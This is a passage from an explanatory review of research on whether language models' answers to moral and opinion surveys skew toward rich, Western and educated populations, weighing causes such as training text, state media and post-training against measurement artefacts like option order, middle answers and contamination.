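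Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about these moral concerns, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries. The total error, measured as a distance across all six concerns, was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers found the same pattern in 63 countries with a second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) conclude in a conference abstract, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, that models reflect Western moral values more accurately and stereotype those of other populations.

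This is stronger evidence for the proposal to predict people's judgments than any test of default answers, because the researchers asked about the people of a named country. It is also compatible with Dillion and colleagues' findings, since their 32 countries barely covered the regions where these errors were largest. However, the main sample was recruited online, so it may be better educated and more cosmopolitan than the populations it represents. People in some countries also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would raise their scores and make a correct estimate look too low.

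Most of these studies used models that are now old. Vicario and colleagues tested only GPT-4o mini, and the main forecasts in the 48-country study came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. McIntyre (2026), in *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American*, reports a newer comparison by Transformer Lab, a Toronto AI company, which found that leading models tend to match Canadian opinion more closely than American opinion on a range of social and political questions. This suggests that the models lean towards the liberal end of the rich world rather than towards the country where most of them were built, but comparing two neighbouring rich countries does not show how closely the same models match opinion in Egypt or Pakistan.

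### Does the language of the question cause the skew?

Tao and colleagues suggested that the models might lean towards self-expression because the prompts were in English, because the training text was skewed, or because the developers' own values had influenced the models. The first explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers can translate the questions and change nothing else.

Durmus and colleagues queried their model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers in Russian still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion. Vicario and colleagues found a similar result with many more languages. For the 48-country study, researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and queried the models in the local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. Dolan reports that the models still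 underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations.

English prompts therefore cannot be the whole cause, but they may contribute, since the language of the prompt affects the answers. In the trolley problems, the models' preferences typically varied by 15 to 25 percentage points between languages.

### Does the training text cause it?

Most researchers blame the training text. People outside rich countries are less likely to be online, and what they write is harder for AI companies to collect, so models learn mostly from Westerners writing in English. Atari and colleagues summed this up as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". But they did not test this explanation. They compared one finished model with many countries and called biased training data the "most likely" source.

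The correlations cannot show that training text is why GPT resembles some countries more than others. Resemblance to GPT rose with the share of a country's population that uses the internet, as that explanation predicts, but the correlation was .69, weaker than the .85 for income and for human development. This is only slight evidence against the explanation, because the share of people online is a rough measure of how much they write. The larger problem is that rich countries have more internet users, more text and more liberal values. GPT might resemble them because it was trained on their text, or because the people who rated its answers shared their values.

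It is also unclear why the model that Durmus and colleagues tested fits Western countries best. Most of its pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who gave feedback on its answers were North American, so either could have produced the skew.

Jin and colleagues' trolley results are evidence against the simple explanation that a model fits people better the more widely their language is spoken. They are weaker evidence against the explanation based on the amount of text in a language, because the number of speakers is a poor measure of that amount. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but much less writing on the web. A proper test would use each language's share of the training data, which most commercial developers do not publish.

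Scarce text could also explain why forecasts rely on stereotypes. Durmus and colleagues suggest that a model with little material from a country learns superficial associations between the country and certain values. In their Russian example, the model justified its answer by citing conservative family values and Orthodox Christianity. People often write about both in connection with Russia, but neither indicates what share of Russians object to sex between unmarried partners.

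### Does state control of the media cause it?

The text in a language may also come from people who do not represent its speakers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million articles from news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets supply a substantial share of the web data in several languages with little text online, reaching 17.8 percent for Uyghur.

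In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of such text through six studies. They searched open training data for state-coordinated articles, then ran pretraining experiments, and then audited commercial models. The experiments are the best available causal evidence for any of these explanations, because researchers who control the training can see how a particular kind of text changes a model. The paper concludes that government control of the media already influences models' output through the training data.

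In their last study, Waight and colleagues compared countries and found that models' answers about governments were more favourable in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They call this result correlational because those countries differ from freer ones in many other ways.

All of this concerns how models describe governments, and a model can describe a government too favourably without misjudging what its citizens think of divorce. The one link to moral judgments comes from Atari, who worked on both *Which Humans?* and the 48-country study and noted that models may estimate moral values more accurately where the press is freer, as in Sweden and the Netherlands. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and have a lot of text online. State media would also have most effect on questions asked in the local language, whereas the skew appears in English too. State media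 may add to the errors in some countries but is unlikely to be the main reason that models lean towards Western values on sex and family life.

### Do the developers cause it?

A developer's nationality explains little. The Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested landed in the self-expressive half of the map along with the American ones. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, found that some Chinese models criticise the Chinese government, even though China regulates what AI companies' products may output on political subjects. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. An earlier comparison, summarised in *Faithful or evasive?*, found that Chinese and American models cluster more by alignment method than by the developer's country.

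Differences between models from the same developer are more informative, because those models are likely to share much of their training text. The positions Nguyen and Ahmad give for some of their models show how large these differences can be.

| Model | Developer | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Alibaba | 2.72 | 3.77 |
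| Qwen2.5-3B | Alibaba | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1.28 | 0.39 |

The two OpenAI models are 3.1 units apart, and the two larger Qwen models are 4.8 units apart. The Qwen gap is greater than the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the study by Tao and colleagues. It is also twice the largest shift Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing the prompt's tone, so tone alone cannot explain it.

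These gaps do not isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, and a very small model may answer survey questions erratically. But the table does rule out the idea that a developer's training text determines how well its models fit different countries.

OpenAI's older models allow a rough comparison of results before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-3. Tao and colleagues found GPT-3 near the world average on the secular axis and GPT-3.5 Turbo well towards the secular end, closest to Sweden. GPT-4, whose training added automated rewards based on written rules, was back near the average. All three models leaned towards self-expression on the other axis.

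The lean towards self-expression may come from the training text, because it was there before the human feedback, while post-training may move a model along the secular axis. Tao and colleagues say they can only speculate, and OpenAI changed much else between these models. The version of GPT-3 they tested had also already been tuned to follow instructions, so its answers don't show what training on the text alone would have produced.

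Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their model that had received different amounts of training on human feedback. To their surprise, they found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's responses resembled. This counts against the view that human feedback creates the skew, but they varied only the amount of feedback, not who gave it. Most of the raters were North American, and feedback mainly from Egyptians or Indonesians might have shifted the responses in a different direction.

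Developers make deliberate choices about values. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compares the values Claude models express in 300,000 real conversations, placing each model on scales such as emotional warmth versus rigour. Anthropic gave each model slightly different character training and hopes eventually to use this method to connect differences in values to differences in training.

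To separate the effects of training text from those of post-training, a developer could train copies of one base model on feedback from raters in different countries, then repeat this with base models trained on different mixtures of languages. Much of the skew would come from the raters if the copies' moral judgments differed widely, and from the text if the copies gave similar judgments while the base models differed.

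## Which groups within a country are predicted best

A model that comes close to a country's average answers can still match some of its people much better than others. Most researchers treat each country as a single unit, so there is less evidence about groups within countries. The evidence suggests that models usually match educated and well-off people best, but most of the gaps are small and some results show the opposite.

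### Americans before and after human feedback

The first large test covered only the United States. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as guns, science and personal relationships. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without mentioning any group, then compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A model's score for a group is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between their answer distributions, so a perfect match scores 1.

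Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any model did. The base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics. The OpenAI models with post-training were closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback.

| | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
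|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The later model fit all of these groups worse, but its fit to rich and liberal Americans fell least, so it ended up closest to them. Much of the overall drop probably occurred because the model typically put more than 99 percent of the probability on one option, which lowers the score against any group whose members disagree with one another.

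Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the favoured groups resembled the people OpenAI had hired to rate answers for an earlier research model. Those raters were mostly young, White or Southeast Asian, and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, along with widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. But OpenAI had not published who rated its commercial models, and AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the base models. The lean also varied by subject, and even text-davinci-003 was closer to conservatives on religion.

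### Thirty countries

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested much newer models on many more people. They used 47 questions about values and opinions from the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which surveyed 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel. In 21 of these questions, the interviewer describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich or who follows tradition, and asks how much the respondent is like that. The rest cover trust, climate change, gender equality, gay rights and a few other political subjects.

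The researchers asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question 20 times in English and took each model's most frequent answer. Two of the ten are the same Mistral model at different levels of reasoning effort. The prompt named no country or group, so the study measures the models' own answers, not their forecasts of how people would answer.

For one person and one question, the alignment score is

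1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / *R*

where *R* is the number of answer options. For example, a person might agree (2 on a scale from 1 to 5) that obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, while a model disagrees (4). The answers are two steps apart, so the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. In their appendix, the researchers describe *R* as the range of the scale, which here is 4 and would give 0.50. Dividing by the range instead of the number of options would make the gaps reported below between a tenth and a quarter larger, depending on the question.

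A person's score is the average over all questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. The main results leave out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer all 20 times. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, so the researchers measured how far each group's score was above or below each model's average, then averaged those differences over the ten models.

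| Better matched | Less well matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.0896 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People who find it easiest to live on their household income | People who find it hardest | 0.0385 |
| Women | Men | 0.0095 |

The models' answers matched people's answers more closely the more education people had, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. The match was also closer for people with higher incomes, white-collar jobs or financially secure childhoods, and weaker for unemployed people. Match scores were 0.01 below average for respondents who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority, and 0.035 below average for Muslims, the lowest of any social group.

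Other results are harder to explain by social advantage. People living on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, higher than people in cities, suburbs or villages. The people who spent the most time online also scored above average, as one would expect if models learn from what people write there, but so did the people who spent the least. Models matched the youngest and oldest respondents worst on average, but this pattern comes from combining models that fit the young better with models that fit the old better.

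Wightman and colleagues checked whether the way people use a rating scale could explain these patterns. They scored an imaginary model that always chose the middle option. It matched some groups better than others because some groups give more extreme answers, but these differences did not account for the main results. They also repeated the analysis with random resamples of the respondents and of each model's 20 answers. The models' overall scores shifted considerably, and DeepSeek V4's could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.65. The differences between groups stayed stable, so they are more trustworthy than any model's overall score.

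### Country and social position

Swedes might match the models better than Bulgarians only because Sweden has more graduates, more comfortable households and more Protestants. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to resemble the whole 30-country sample. They used 15 social traits to estimate how likely each respondent was to live in their own country, then weighted each person by 1 divided by that probability, in addition to the survey's usual weights. This gives more influence to people who are unusual for their country but common elsewhere. A Bulgarian with an estimated 5 percent chance of living in Bulgaria would count 20 times, and one with a 50 percent chance would count twice.

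Reweighting brought the national scores only slightly closer together, which suggests that countries' social make-up explains little of the gaps between them. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by 1 percent for DeepSeek V4 and by 15 percent for Mistral Large, with the other models in between. For six of the ten models, the change was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People with very low probabilities would have received very large weights, so the researchers raised any probability below 1 percent to 1 percent. They also tried dropping those respondents, and then everyone below 5 percent. A few countries, notably Israel, changed position, but the general order and spread remained. The test is weakest on religion, because even after reweighting, the countries still differed noticeably in religious denomination, the trait with the widest gap between groups.

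The researchers also measured how much of the variation in individual scores country and social traits could explain. Country alone explained 7 percent for Mistral Large, 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15 and 22 percent for the other models. All 15 social traits together explained about as much as country or less. Country and traits combined explained between 28 and 43 percent, so each adds information that the other lacks. Allowing the traits to interact with one another or with country improved the predictions little for most models, which suggests that social differences in fit are similar across Europe.

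On the 21 descriptions of personal values alone, country explained much less for six of the ten models. Two people in different countries may care equally about equality or tradition but still disagree about gay couples adopting children.

### How much the gaps matter

Most of these gaps are small. On a five-point question, the income gap of 0.0385 is about a fifth of a step, so the models' answers are only slightly closer to those of people who live comfortably than to those of people who struggle on their income. The gap between women and men is about a twentieth of a step, and Claude Opus 4.7's answers were slightly closer to men's. Even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step. These gaps are much smaller than those that studies have found between world regions.

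However, a small average gap can hide a large one on a few questions. If two groups differed by an average of 0.0385 across 40 questions and the whole difference came from five of them, the gap on those five would average 0.31, or about a step and a half on a five-point scale. This gap would be a serious problem for anyone using the model to judge those five subjects.

Wightman and colleagues suspect a similar explanation for the results on religion. Several questions concern homosexuality and gender equality, and most models either refused to answer these or supported equal rights. People with traditional views would match the models less well on these questions even if they matched them on everything else. The same questions might explain why the models matched women better than men. Vicario and colleagues traced much of the skew between countries to similar subjects, which makes this plausible,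 but it cannot be confirmed from the published group scores, because they are averages over all the questions. The main results may understate the gaps on contested subjects, because most of the eight excluded questions were about controversial topics or specific institutions.

The survey is also only partly about morality. Of the 47 questions, five are about trust in people or institutions, and six are about climate change, mostly its causes and what is likely to be done about it. A person can doubt that governments will act on climate change without making a moral judgment. The study is good evidence that models resemble some social groups more than others, but weaker evidence about whose moral judgments they predict.

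### The educated and the majority

A model can predict the moral judgments of educated people better than those of others, or those of the majority better than those of minorities. It may have one of these faults without the other.

In a hypothetical country, 40 percent of adults have a degree. Of these graduates, 70 percent call an act acceptable, compared with 30 percent of other adults and 46 percent of adults overall. A model that answers "acceptable" therefore matches the majority view among graduates but not among all adults. A model that predicts the national figure exactly still fits non-graduates better, because they are the larger group. Its total variation distance is 0.16 from non-graduates and 0.24 from graduates.

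A poor fit to a small group may therefore mean only that the model is predicting the whole population. In the European study, however, the fit kept improving with education up to people with doctorates, a small group at one end of the educational scale. Averaging over the whole public would not produce that pattern, so it is evidence of a skew towards the educated.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 models with downloadable weights to rate how offensive, polite or intimate short texts were, and compared the models' probabilities with 43,402 ratings from 971 people. Without any demographic information, the models best matched White and college-educated raters. The average gap between how closely they matched White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. The larger gap equals moving more than a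 third of the answers by one step on the five-point scale. The models matched men and women almost equally well.

Post-training can't be the only cause of these gaps, because the base models had them too. That seems to conflict with OpinionQA, where base models were closest to Americans with low incomes. The subjects differ, but scoring may also explain part of the conflict. Occhipinti and colleagues point out that a model that spreads its probability widely tends to score better against a group whose members disagree widely, even if it has learned no more about that group. They checked their group comparisons using only the most common answer, which avoids this problem. In OpinionQA, this scoring effect could account for some of the base models' apparent closeness to poorer Americans.

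Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) provide evidence closer to moral judgment in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked people and 26 models for "reasonable" quantities in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers were closer to those of people with a bachelor's degree, White people, people aged 45 or over, and men. The difference was largest for education, at a quarter of a standard deviation, and smallest for gender, at a tenth. The gender result is the reverse of the European one, so it isn't safe to generalize about men and women from either.

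These differences are also less certain than they appear from the reported statistics. Patel and colleagues built thousands of artificial sets of answers by mixing real participants' responses, then tested those sets as if each were a separate observation. Only about 250 people had been asked for reasonable quantities, while the rest gave ideal ones. When the researchers compared the groups question by question, people's answers differed clearly on only three of the 25 questions.

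About 59 percent of those participants had at least a bachelor's degree, although most American adults do not have one. A model that fits graduates well will therefore also fit the sample's average well. The same problem could affect the high American correlations that Dillion and colleagues reported, because they did not match their participants to the population on education.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found the opposite lean in seven reward models, which developers use during post-training to score a language model's answers in place of human raters. On questions from OpinionQA, the reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The rankings of income groups were almost the same for all seven (average correlation 0.91), but those of education groups agreed much less (0.42). Training on human preferences therefore does not always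 produce a model that matches graduates best.

### When the prompt names the group

All these results come from prompts that mention no group. Naming the group helps less than one might hope.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether describing a group to a language model brings its answers closer to that group's, using 22 American groups and 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and kept whichever description worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the described group's, but often by a similar amount for every group, so the groups that the models had matched worst were still matched worst.

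Occhipinti and colleagues found that adding a demographic profile to the prompt had little average effect on instruction-trained models, but it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The shift away from minority groups' ratings was greatest for offensiveness, and it grew when profiles combined two traits. The researchers compared 11 pairs of base and instruction-trained versions of the same models. The base versions did not show this asymmetry, so the researchers identify instruction training as a possible source.

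Profiles work even less well for predicting individuals. When Dillion and colleagues gave a model seven facts about each survey participant, the correlation between its answers and the participant's was only 0.28.

A developer could instead retrain a model on the groups it fits worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, did this with Bielik, a Polish model. They compared its answers with World Values Survey data for 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education, and retrained it on the five it matched worst. The model improved on all five, and its misfit fell by 16.8 percent. But the worst-matched groups shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people, a change that a developer who checked only the five targeted groups would have missed.

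## The view that the measured skew is partly an artefact

A language model's answers to survey questions written for people can depend heavily on details of the test, such as whether "strongly agree" comes first or last in the list. Critics of these tests claim that a model's answers match those of no real population, and that small changes to a test change the results as much as culture does. If they are right, a country's answers may come out closest to a model's because of how the test works.

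### Machine bias

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, reports an experiment in which models answered survey questionnaires in place of people. On each topic, the models' answers varied little and were strongly biased, but the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next, a pattern the researchers call "machine bias". According to the preprint's abstract, the answers to each question reach only a small region of social space, and that region changes from question to question.

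Suppose a model's answers are closest to those of retired farmers on gun control, young graduates on divorce and shopkeepers on immigration. Each answer is biased, but the model doesn't represent any of these groups. A researcher who averaged over the three questions would still find a "best-matched" group, because some group's average will always be closest to the model's.

For this reason, the preprint asks for stricter evidence of social bias. According to *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a French commentary that quotes it at length, researchers must show that a model consistently favours one person's or group's position. A simple check is whether the group that comes first on half the questions also comes first on the other half.

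People's opinions on different questions are also correlated. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) tested whether models' answers are correlated in the same way. Four small models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey many times, and each run counted as one respondent. Libovický then calculated the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, and compared the models' correlations with those of people in six countries.

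On Libovický's measure, the correlations between answers to different questions were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart for any two countries. One Mistral model came about as close to Americans' average answers as people in other Western countries do, but its correlations were 1.62 away from the Americans'. The model combined opinions in ways that people in none of these countries do, though larger models might do better.

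### Changes of format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the four options and varied whether the models answered with an option's number or its text, neither of which affects what a question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of 15 countries.

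That comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, almost three times the spread between countries. National averages can differ by much less than a step, but a model that gives a single fixed reply can change its answer only in whole steps. Still, many of the studies that report a skew collect this kind of reply.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the distance between a model and real people was 6.1 times the distance between the people of two countries. That fell to 1.9 times after software improved the prompt using real survey answers, so another country's answers were still, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than the model's answers. The gap probably depends partly on how the question is asked, since naming a nationality is only one way to ask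 for a forecast.

In a third experiment, the models chose between cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking them to give reasons before the rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The way a program picks tokens also affects the measured skew. When the Mistral model Libovický tested gave its reasons first, its mean squared difference from Americans' averages was 0.022 if the program sampled its answers and 0.188 if the program always picked the most likely token. The first figure is typical of the differences between Western countries. The second is far greater than the largest difference between any two of the six countries, which was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

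Khan and colleagues show that one wording and one setting are too few for such tests, but say their results do not make the tests "fundamentally invalid".

### Refusals

Models often decline to answer sensitive questions, which tend to be the ones that divide countries most. Leaving these out can hide a skew, because the milder questions that remain produce smaller gaps. Refusals also affect which models researchers test. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) used the older GPT-3.5 Instruct partly because newer models such as GPT-4 refused more often.

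People also decline to answer, and how researchers treat these non-answers can create a skew. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various acts are in named countries. They put people's answers on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable) and counted refusals and "don't know" as 0.

Suppose 30 percent of a country's respondents decline a question about homosexuality and the rest average −0.9. If the declined answers are counted as 0, the recorded average is 0.7 × −0.9 = −0.63, and a model that correctly predicts −0.9 appears to be wrong by 0.27. The model will therefore seem less accurate for countries where more people decline such questions.

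### Answers in the middle

A model can also look accurate by giving answers that are never far from any country's average, such as always answering 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| People's answers | Gap between averages, in steps | Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half answer 1, half answer 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A fifth give each answer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Everyone answers 5 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

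A researcher who compares only average answers will conclude that the model matches the two divided countries perfectly and the united one badly, even though its answers contain no information about any of the three. Comparing full distributions of answers removes the false advantage for the country split between extremes, but not for the country whose answers are evenly spread.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all the countries it tested were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension. A model that answers this way will seem to fit best the countries whose own values are near the middle.

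Including a neutral option can also hide a model's preference, and omitting it can create one. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that the model valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues repeated the test with 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale it chose "no preference" every time.

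A model that spreads probability evenly over all the options gets much the same result as one that always chooses the middle. Its Wasserstein distances from the three imaginary countries would then be 0.20, 0 and 0.50. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that many older models come close to doing this. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a census survey on matters such as income and health insurance.

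The models tended to favour whichever option was labelled "A", so the researchers averaged the results over different orders of the options. In their illustration, which uses the question of whether a person has given birth in the past year, "yes" gets about 88 percent of the probability when it comes first and 16 percent when it comes second. The average is 52 percent, close to an even split, although most people answer "no". After this correction, even the GPT-4 version closest to the American public gave answers that were nearer to an even spread across the options than to the public's answers on 19 of the 25 questions.

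This explains some earlier findings. On OpinionQA's questions, low-income and moderate Americans give the most evenly spread answers in their categories, while people over 65 and widowed people give the least even. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models match the first two groups best and the last two worst. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship across countries on GlobalOpinionQA's questions.

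*On Using Self-Report Studies to Analyze Language Models* (Pikuliak, 2024) compared the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues had tested on GlobalOpinionQA with a baseline that gives every answer option equal probability. The baseline's average similarity to human answers was 0.664, and the model's was 0.659. The two scores were very similar for most Western countries, including the United States. The model therefore matched Americans' answers about as closely as someone could without reading the questions.

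Pikuliak also found results for a second Anthropic model in the data behind the study's website. The United States and Britain ranked highest, but South Africa, Ethiopia, Mali and Kenya were in the top ten, and Sweden and Denmark were in the bottom ten. Pikuliak suspects that much of this ranking is noise. The countries had also answered different sets of questions, with 1,129 answered by Germany and 119 by Belgium.

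When a model puts nearly all its probability on one reply, the fault has the opposite effect and favours countries whose people mostly agree.

### Surveys in the training text

Survey organisations publish their results and news articles repeat them, so a model's training text may contain the answers to the test, a problem known as contamination. This can create a skew if the text covers some countries' results more than others', because the model can recall the better-covered figures without being any better at predicting new ones. Contamination can also hide a skew. GPT-4o came very close to Jordan's position on the cultural map when the prompt named Jordan, but the map is widely reproduced, and the model could have learned the position from it.

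Contamination matters more for forecasts than for a model's own answers, because only a forecast calls for a particular country's figures. The best protection is to test models on results published after their training ended. Dillion and colleagues did this and found rich Western countries among both the best and the worst predicted. Contamination may therefore have exaggerated the skew in other forecasting tests, although the choice of countries and questions could also explain the difference.

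### Questions that change their meaning

A survey question has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Many questions probably lack it. Suppose people in two countries disapprove of divorce equally, but people in the second avoid the ends of a ten-point scale. The averages might be 1.5 in the first country and 3 in the second. A model that answers 3 then seems to share the second country's values, when it matches only that country's way of using the scale.

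Differences in how people understand a word can also hide a skew. If people in two countries understand "democracy" differently, they may give it the same average rating for different reasons. A model that gives that rating will seem to fit both countries, even if it uses the word only in one country's sense.

The choice of questions can also favour some countries. Pikuliak found that the Anthropic model's answers were more similar to those of countries where people often called something a "major threat" (a correlation of 0.56). This may be because the model often chooses that option, or because the polls mostly ask about threats that worry Western countries, and Pikuliak's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

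Researchers sometimes reword the questions for the models, too. To reduce refusals, Libovický replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life". People may judge their own lives differently from human life in general, so a gap between their answers and a model's might come from the new wording.

### Wealth and the West

Qi and colleagues asked whether the skew towards WEIRD countries is due to those countries being Western. They compared GPT-3.5 Instruct's answer probabilities on 47 World Values Survey questions about social values with the response distributions of 64 countries and territories. They measured each part of the WEIRD label separately, using, for example, years of schooling for "educated" and national income per person for "rich". They then estimated how well each part predicted the model's fit to a country's responses, holding the other parts constant.

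| | Change in distance (standardized) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | −0.47 | 0.004 |
| Western | −0.32 | 0.047 |
| Democratic | −0.13 | 0.185 |
| Educated | −0.12 | 0.355 |
| Industrialized | 0.01 | 0.908 |

A negative number means a closer fit. Wealth was the strongest predictor, and the result for "Western" was barely statistically significant. The model fit two clusters of countries relatively well. One contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained Russia and much of East Asia. Telling the model to answer as an average person from a named country weakened the links with wealth and the West but did not remove them.

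The skew remains in this test, though "rich" describes it better than "Western". But the five measures overlap heavily, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from 64 countries. The study also doesn't rule out the fault that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues identified. If people in richer countries give more evenly spread answers to these questions, a model with evenly spread probabilities would match their answers better even if it had learned nothing about them.

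### Neutrality in sixteen languages

Researchers can also test models without multiple-choice questions. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, including gender, religion and immigration. For each combination of model, language and topic, they asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish passages in favour from passages against, then used it to find where the neutral passages fell between the two sides.

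About 88 percent of the variation in these scores was between passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic. The researchers attribute this variation to differences in the wording of the prompts, because it did not shrink when they set the temperature to zero. This strongly supports Khan and colleagues' warning about tests that use a single prompt.

The remaining 12 percent was systematic. Language and its interaction with topic accounted for 62 percent of it, topic alone for 26 percent, and everything involving the choice of model for only 12 percent. Refusals did not cause the pattern, since language's share was even larger without them. The average of ten models also predicted the eleventh model's pattern fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.61. Random biases in each model would not produce that agreement, but some of it may come from the translated phrases,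 which were the same for all the models.

The researchers compared the pattern with World Values Survey answers on 11 of the topics and found no significant correlation on any of them, though 16 languages are too few for a sensitive test. The method also cannot show whether models favour the West in general. It locates neutral text between two sides that the same model wrote, so it would miss a bias that shifted the neutral text and both sides together.

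### What the repeated results support

Those who think the skew is real reply that different methods keep finding it in the same direction. Atari and colleagues found it by correlating average answers, Durmus and colleagues by comparing probabilities, and Tao and colleagues by placing models on the cultural map. Vicario and colleagues found it across many prompt languages. Mohammadi and colleagues found it in models' forecasts for named countries, using the World Values Survey and a Pew survey. The forecasts' average correlation with people's answers was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere.

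Random error cannot fully explain the skew, because rich and socially liberal countries keep coming out near the top on different topics. But a flaw shared by many studies would also produce a recurring pattern. Several of the studies use the same wave of the World Values Survey, so they share its wording, its missing answers and any differences in how evenly countries' answers are spread. Even the gap between the correlations of 0.82 and 0.61 may be partly an artefact, because correlations tend to be lower where people condemn nearly every act on a list and the averages for those acts lie close together.

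Some evidence of skew is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Wightman and colleagues found that a model which always chose the middle option could not reproduce their main results within Europe. Middle answers also cannot explain why GPT-4o mini's ratings of homosexuality, abortion and divorce clustered around values typical of Western countries. The evidence for a lean towards rich, liberal societies is good on these subjects.

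On other subjects, machine bias may be the better description. GPT-4o mini's strictness about fare dodging and tax cheating, for example, was not typical of Western countries either. Khan and colleagues found that how countries group on a few cultural dimensions poorly predicts how they group on all six, both in human data and in models' answers. A model's skew on sexual morality is therefore weak evidence of how well it matches people's views on honesty or authority.

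The size of the skew and the exact ranking of countries remain uncertain, especially for forecasts. To show that a model really predicts Swedes better than Nigerians, a researcher would need to vary the wording and order of the options, use survey results published after the model was trained, and report how well two simple baselines fit each country's answers, one that always picks the middle option and one that spreads its predictions evenly across the options.

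## The view that models erase disagreement

A model could match the majority in every country and still hide that large minorities disagree. Critics say that models flatten a range of human views into one, and they mostly blame post-training. Good evidence shows that models' verdicts vary too little on contested questions. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the measure usually used to detect lost variety also falls when a predictor has too little information.

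### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

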